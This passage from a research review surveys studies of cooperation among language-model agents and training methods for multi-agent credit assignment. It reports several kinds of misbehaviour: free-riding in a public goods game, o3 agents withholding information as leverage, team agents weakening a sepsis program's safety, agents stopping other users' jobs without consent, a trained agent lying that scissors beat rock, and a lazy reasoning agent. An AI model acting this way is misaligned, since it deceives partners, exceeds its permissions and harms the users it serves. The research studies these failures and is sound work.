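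| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One explanation from o1-mini was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is a failure of incentive, because o1-mini interpreted the payoffs correctly and acted on them. But the explanation also assumed that o1-mini's goal was to maximise its own payoff.

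These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the free-riding. For o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 at the low reasoning setting to 12.6 at the high one, although the high setting produced more free-riding than the other settings. The results for the high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Malenfant's results show that some newer models help even at a loss to themselves.

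Even if a model cooperates when told to, cooperation still depends on whether users tell it to. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In the public goods game with groups of four, 40% of users ended up with a collective attitude, and total payoffs were 65% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, these figures fell to 11% and 4%.

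A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. According to Willis and colleagues, small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective agents by chance. Such all-collective groups can earn enough for other users to copy them.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether models cooperate when helping has no private cost. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks worth $10,000 each. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them, and each task required four. Agents could see who had each piece, ask for it, and send copies for free. Sending a piece didn't change the sender's own revenue, but the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue.

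A simple program completed about 204 tasks by asking for every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. The table shows each model's result as a percentage of that number. Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which the system made all the requests or answered all of them, to find out where the agents fell short.

| Model | Agents do everything | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
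| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash did well when the system made the requests, so its agents were willing to share but poor at asking for what they needed. OpenAI's o3 did well only when the system answered the requests. Its agents could do the tasks but often withheld information. In 39.3% of the private notes they wrote before acting, they discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one they called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agents never discussed this in their notes.

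Yadav and colleagues also attribute the low scores of o3-mini and GPT-5-mini to unwillingness to share. This explanation is less certain for o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests when its agents made them themselves. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the system made the requests instead, which should not have happened if willingness to share were the only limit. The system asked every holder of every missing piece, so the agents may have struggled with the number of messages.

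The researchers then tried three changes separately. In the first, they explicitly told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. In the third, they hid other agents' results. The table shows how the number of completed tasks changed for four of the models.

| Model | Explicit instructions | Sender's bonus | Hiding others' results |
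| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

Some of the largest gains started from very low scores. The bonus brought o3 to about 49% of the maximum, and hiding results brought GPT-4.1-mini to only about 12%. Each bonus was 10% of a task's value, but a task required four pieces, so its bonuses could total 40% of that value. The bonuses came from outside the group, so they didn't reduce anyone's revenue.

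The bonus helped o3 most, but explicit instructions also nearly doubled its output without changing any payoff. Its agents gained nothing directly by withholding information and seem to have treated a shared task as a negotiation. Hiding others' results had mixed effects, which are hard to interpret because the researchers also removed the agents' earlier private notes from their memory. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

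### When nobody checks the whole system

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a common goal and no payoff to divide. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

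The agents could not meet both targets. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 would bring the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In another task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

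In the sepsis task, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams did, on average across the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. The manager gave each coder one part of the program, and the coders often didn't test the whole program or fix problems outside their own part. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours explained 84% of it.

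That estimate depends on how another language model labelled the transcripts. The researchers told this model how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although they required it to support the labels with quotations. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to edit any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams' safety back to the level of single agents. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor reviewing each coder's work reliably closed the gap.

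The coders had no private reason to overlook sepsis cases, so this was a failure of procedure. A shared reward would have given them all an interest in a safe program, which was already their stated goal, but they still would have had no instruction to test it.

### One agent for each user

When each agent works for a different user, conflicting interests could also make a team fail. Paliskara and colleagues found that teams sharing a computing budget did much worse than a single agent serving everyone, but much of their evidence suggests procedural problems. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this, because an agent that never acts doesn't get its own user's jobs done.

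On average, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario. An action that harms one user can therefore help the group, for instance by freeing computing time for a more important job.

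Adding a lead improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. Teams also failed to set priorities when four users wanted to add changes to a shared program before a deadline. On this task, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. When the researchers told the agents the priority order, the teams reached about 97%, even without a lead.

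In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Teams of Opus 5 agents did this for 70.5% of urgent patients. When they failed, it was often because they booked a later day instead. The researchers then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

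Having a lead agent made little difference when personal assistants arranged a group order or booking. In each case, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent this request beforehand, but it had received the message in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs. The repeats succeeded 45.5% of the time with no changes, 47.4% when only a lead could check out, and 73.1% when the agent could not check out until it had read its messages.

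## Language models trained on individual or team rewards

Many language models start with a tendency to cooperate, which they acquire from human writing and earlier training. Piche and colleagues tested whether this tendency lasts when a model learns from its own reward in a social dilemma.

### Three games for two players

They used three games of ten rounds each. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The prompts labeled the actions A and B and did not name the game, so that models could not simply rely on what they had learned about it in training.

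In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a given player. Both can see all the values but cannot talk. Each proposes how many of each item to keep. If together they ask for more of an item than there is, each receives a share proportional to its request.

Trust-and-Split has ten coins and adds private information. Each player gets a rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Neither player can see the other's hand, so each sends a message before they make their proposals.

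Suppose the player with the winning hand asks for all ten coins. If the other player asks for none, their rewards are 100 and 0. If it also asks for all ten, each gets five coins, and their rewards are 50 and 5. Asking for the coins raises the low-value player's reward by 5 and lowers its partner's by 50. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50 per round if the low-value player always asks for none, and 27.5 if both always ask for all ten. By the earlier formula for two players, passing on a tenth of their rewards to each other would be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

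### Greedy agents and exploitable ones

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Each model played against itself, and each side learned only from its own reward.

Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models sometimes cooperated at first but defected more over time. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins. They had the information they needed to divide the coins well, so the failure came from their incentives.

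The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on the sum of both players' rewards in Trust-and-Split. The table compares this model with agents trained on their own reward and with Advantage Alignment, which is explained below. The figures are average rewards per round over eight training runs.

| Training method | With a partner trained the same way | Against a greedy partner | Greedy partner's reward |
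| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards came close to the best possible result when paired with each other. Against a greedy partner, they earned less than they would have by being greedy too. The greedy partner earned barely more than each agent in a cooperating pair, while the pair's total fell from about 100 to 68.

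This weakness comes from the reward itself. When a low-value player faces a greedy partner, giving up the coins raises the pair's total from 55 to 100. An agent that maximises the total should therefore keep giving them up, even after meeting many such partners, unless refusing would change how the partner plays later. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents faced the same risk in the prisoner's dilemma.

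Shared reward is therefore safer when one developer trains all the agents that will meet. If other people can bring their own agents, they have a reason to bring greedy ones.

### Making cooperation depend on the partner

Advantage Alignment gives weight to the partner's reward only when the agent itself has been doing well. Piche and colleagues adapted it from earlier work with small networks. An advantage is how much better a player did from a given turn onwards than it did in comparable games. Leaving out the discounts that give distant turns less weight, the update uses

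credit for a turn = own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

where β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 0.5, and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, cooperating gets a credit of −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training reinforces it. If they add up to −2, the credit is −4, and training discourages it. A fixed mixture of the two rewards would treat both cases alike.

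The agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and defected against defectors after losing the first round. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a greedy player they earned 82.0, while a program that always cooperated earned 68.3. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero and kept the rest of the method, the agents became greedy in all three games.

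Advantage Alignment was less reliable than training on the sum. In Trust-and-Split, two of its eight runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. An agent trained on the sum would earn more on average than one trained with Advantage Alignment if fewer than about half of its partners were greedy, assuming the rest were trained the same way it was.

But Advantage Alignment also gives the partner a reason to cooperate. A greedy agent earns 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, while two Advantage Alignment agents earn 41.6 together. When the researchers trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. It sometimes insisted that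 scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

Prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other games. Three Advantage Alignment runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. All the games had two players, so an agent could punish a defector without hurting anyone else. In a larger group this is often impossible, as in Clean Up, where an agent that stops cleaning the river harms everyone.

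### A lazy agent in a reasoning team

When agents work together on one question for one user, there may be no individual result to reward. In Zhang's collection of work on teams of language models up to May 2026, ten entries used a shared reward, fifteen combined several kinds, and only four used an individual reward.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a lazy agent in ReMA, an existing system for solving maths problems. In ReMA, two agents take turns until they reach an answer. A planning agent proposes the next step, and a reasoning agent carries it out. Both agents are the same model with different prompts. Training gives every turn the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

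After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that agent's turn and checked how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. This measure doesn't distinguish useful from harmful influence, since a confident mistake may also change the next turn, but a turn with almost no influence is unlikely to have helped.

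Zhang and colleagues attribute the reasoning agent's low effort to the training objective, which divides the credit for each attempt by its number of turns. If the team reaches the right answer once in two turns and once in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore favours steps that end the conversation sooner. Early in training, attempts in which the reasoning agent did little were also shorter, so this bias favoured them. The agent wasn't free-riding, because it faced no penalty for effort.

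Zhang and colleagues argue that the bias favours short attempts even when the answer is wrong. Their formula implies the opposite for wrong answers, because it penalises each turn more heavily when the attempt is short. The pressure to finish early should therefore depend on how often the team succeeds.

To fix this, they stop dividing by the number of turns and add a small reward for influencing the next turn. They average the estimate of influence over similar turns in other attempts to make it less noisy. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and reward this when it makes a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests.

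| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA team, same credit for every turn | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Team with the remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Without the remedy, the trained team did worse than a single agent. With it, the reasoning agent's influence grew during training, and the team did best.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the smaller model on four of the benchmarks, removing one part of the remedy at a time. The full method averaged 50.0%. Removing the reward for influence lowered this to 43.6%, and restoring the division by the number of turns lowered it to 45.0%. That last version still beat ReMA's 41.0%, so the division explains only part of ReMA's poor results.

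### Comparing each agent with its own average

Some developers avoid dividing the credit. Moonshot, for example, trains only the orchestrator. Others keep the team's reward but change what they compare it with.

Standard GRPO compares every agent with the team's average, which can distort the training of an agent that takes part in only some attempts. Suppose a team succeeds in four of eight attempts, but in only one of the four that involve its search agent. That success counts as +0.5 relative to the team's average of 0.5, and each of the three failures counts as −0.5. On balance, training discourages whatever the search agent did, even though the team may have called on it only when an attempt was already going badly.

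*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each agent's results with that agent's own average. In the example, this average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Across the agent's turns, these values add up to zero, and training only separates its better turns from its worse ones. The method also scales each agent's credit by how much that agent's results vary, which prevents sudden, oversized updates.

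Across four combinations of model and team, training with separate averages instead of standard GRPO raised the average score on maths problems from 57.6% to 60.8%. On questions that required searching, the average rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but most of that gain came from one case. In that case, the team trained with standard GRPO stopped calling its search agent and scored 28.0%, while the team trained with separate averages scored 43.8%. The average gain in the other three search cases was 1.8 percentage points.

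This remedy takes little extra computation because it needs no extra attempts. But every agent learns from the team's result, so an agent that wrote something useless in a successful attempt still gets credit for it.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value estimates an agent's contribution by averaging what it adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. Suppose a team has a planner and two searchers, A and B, who would find the same fact. The team earns 1 for a correct answer, which requires the planner and at least one searcher. In each order, the agent that completes a working team gets the 1.

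| Order of joining | Planner adds | Searcher A adds | Searcher B adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, planner, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, planner, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The difference reward would give the planner 1 and each searcher 0, because the team still succeeds if either searcher is missing. Both searchers might then learn that searching is pointless, although the team would fail if both stopped. Shapley values give each searcher some credit, and the values for all the agents always add up to the team's reward.

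In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language models on these values. They argue that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work, but in this example B earns 1/6 by doing so. If only A searched, A and the planner would get 1/2 each. When B also searches, A's credit falls to 1/6, although the answer is no better. Shapley values can therefore reward redundant work that the difference reward would not. Yang and colleagues did not test their theoretical framework.

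The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of agents. The designer needs a result for every possible combination of agents, which means 8 combinations for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Each combination may need several runs because language models' answers are partly random.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, an approximate method that hides one helper's work at a time and checks whether the team would still have succeeded. Ten helpers therefore need ten checks. The resulting credit amounts to a difference reward, so both searchers in the example would again get zero. SHARP adds this credit to the team's reward and a reward for using tools correctly. The planner gets credit based on the average of its helpers' positive contributions.

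SHARP averaged 32.56% on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81% for the best method that gave the whole team the same reward. On one set, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.00% to 47.60%, crediting only the helpers raised it to 48.00%, and crediting both raised it to 50.76%.

Training with SHARP reduced the share of helper calls that harmed the result from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share that helped from 11.03% to 12.96%. By this measure, more than four-fifths of calls made no difference. Some may have been useless, but others may have gone to helpers that could replace each other, like the two searchers.

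### Replaying the conversation with a different message

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tests removing one agent from teams in which one model reasons about the problem and another solves it. It also tests a method that needs less computation, in which the models rate themselves and each other but the correctness of the answer still counts most. Both methods often helped on maths problems, but the gains varied across models and tests.

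Removing an agent measures how much its presence contributes rather than how good its message was. It also leaves the next agent with a gap in the conversation that would rarely occur in normal use. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, therefore replace the message instead. Their method, C3, samples several messages the agent could have written and has the rest of the team finish from each one.

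In a team of two, for example, C3 draws two plans and has the second agent write four solutions for each. If one plan leads to three correct answers and the other to one, their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The better plan gets a credit of +0.5 and the worse one −0.5. Because four solutions share each plan, this takes 10 messages, while eight separate attempts would take 16. In one comparison, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than the critic-based MAPPO.

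On the MATH500 test, teams trained with C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when every message in an attempt got the same credit and 69.3% with MAPPO. These scores are averages over five training runs with a tight limit on answer length. C3's lead was small or absent on two easier tests. In a comparison that allowed longer answers, with one training run per method, C3 raised the untrained team's average score across four tests by 2.3 percentage points and MAPPO raised it by 1.2. Part of the gain on MATH500 may therefore come from learning to answer briefly.

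C3 is also less useful for early messages in some long chains. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative opening messages twice, using a separate half of the replays each time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents but 0.01 with ten agents and the same number of replays per message. It fell mainly because different opening messages led to nearly the same results in the longer chain, though the replays were also somewhat noisier.

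Replay also requires a record of everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has deleted a file, restarting the conversation from an earlier message doesn't bring the file back. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that when conditions missing from the text affect the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the text alone even whether an action helped or harmed, because two situations can have identical records although the action helps in one and harms in the other.
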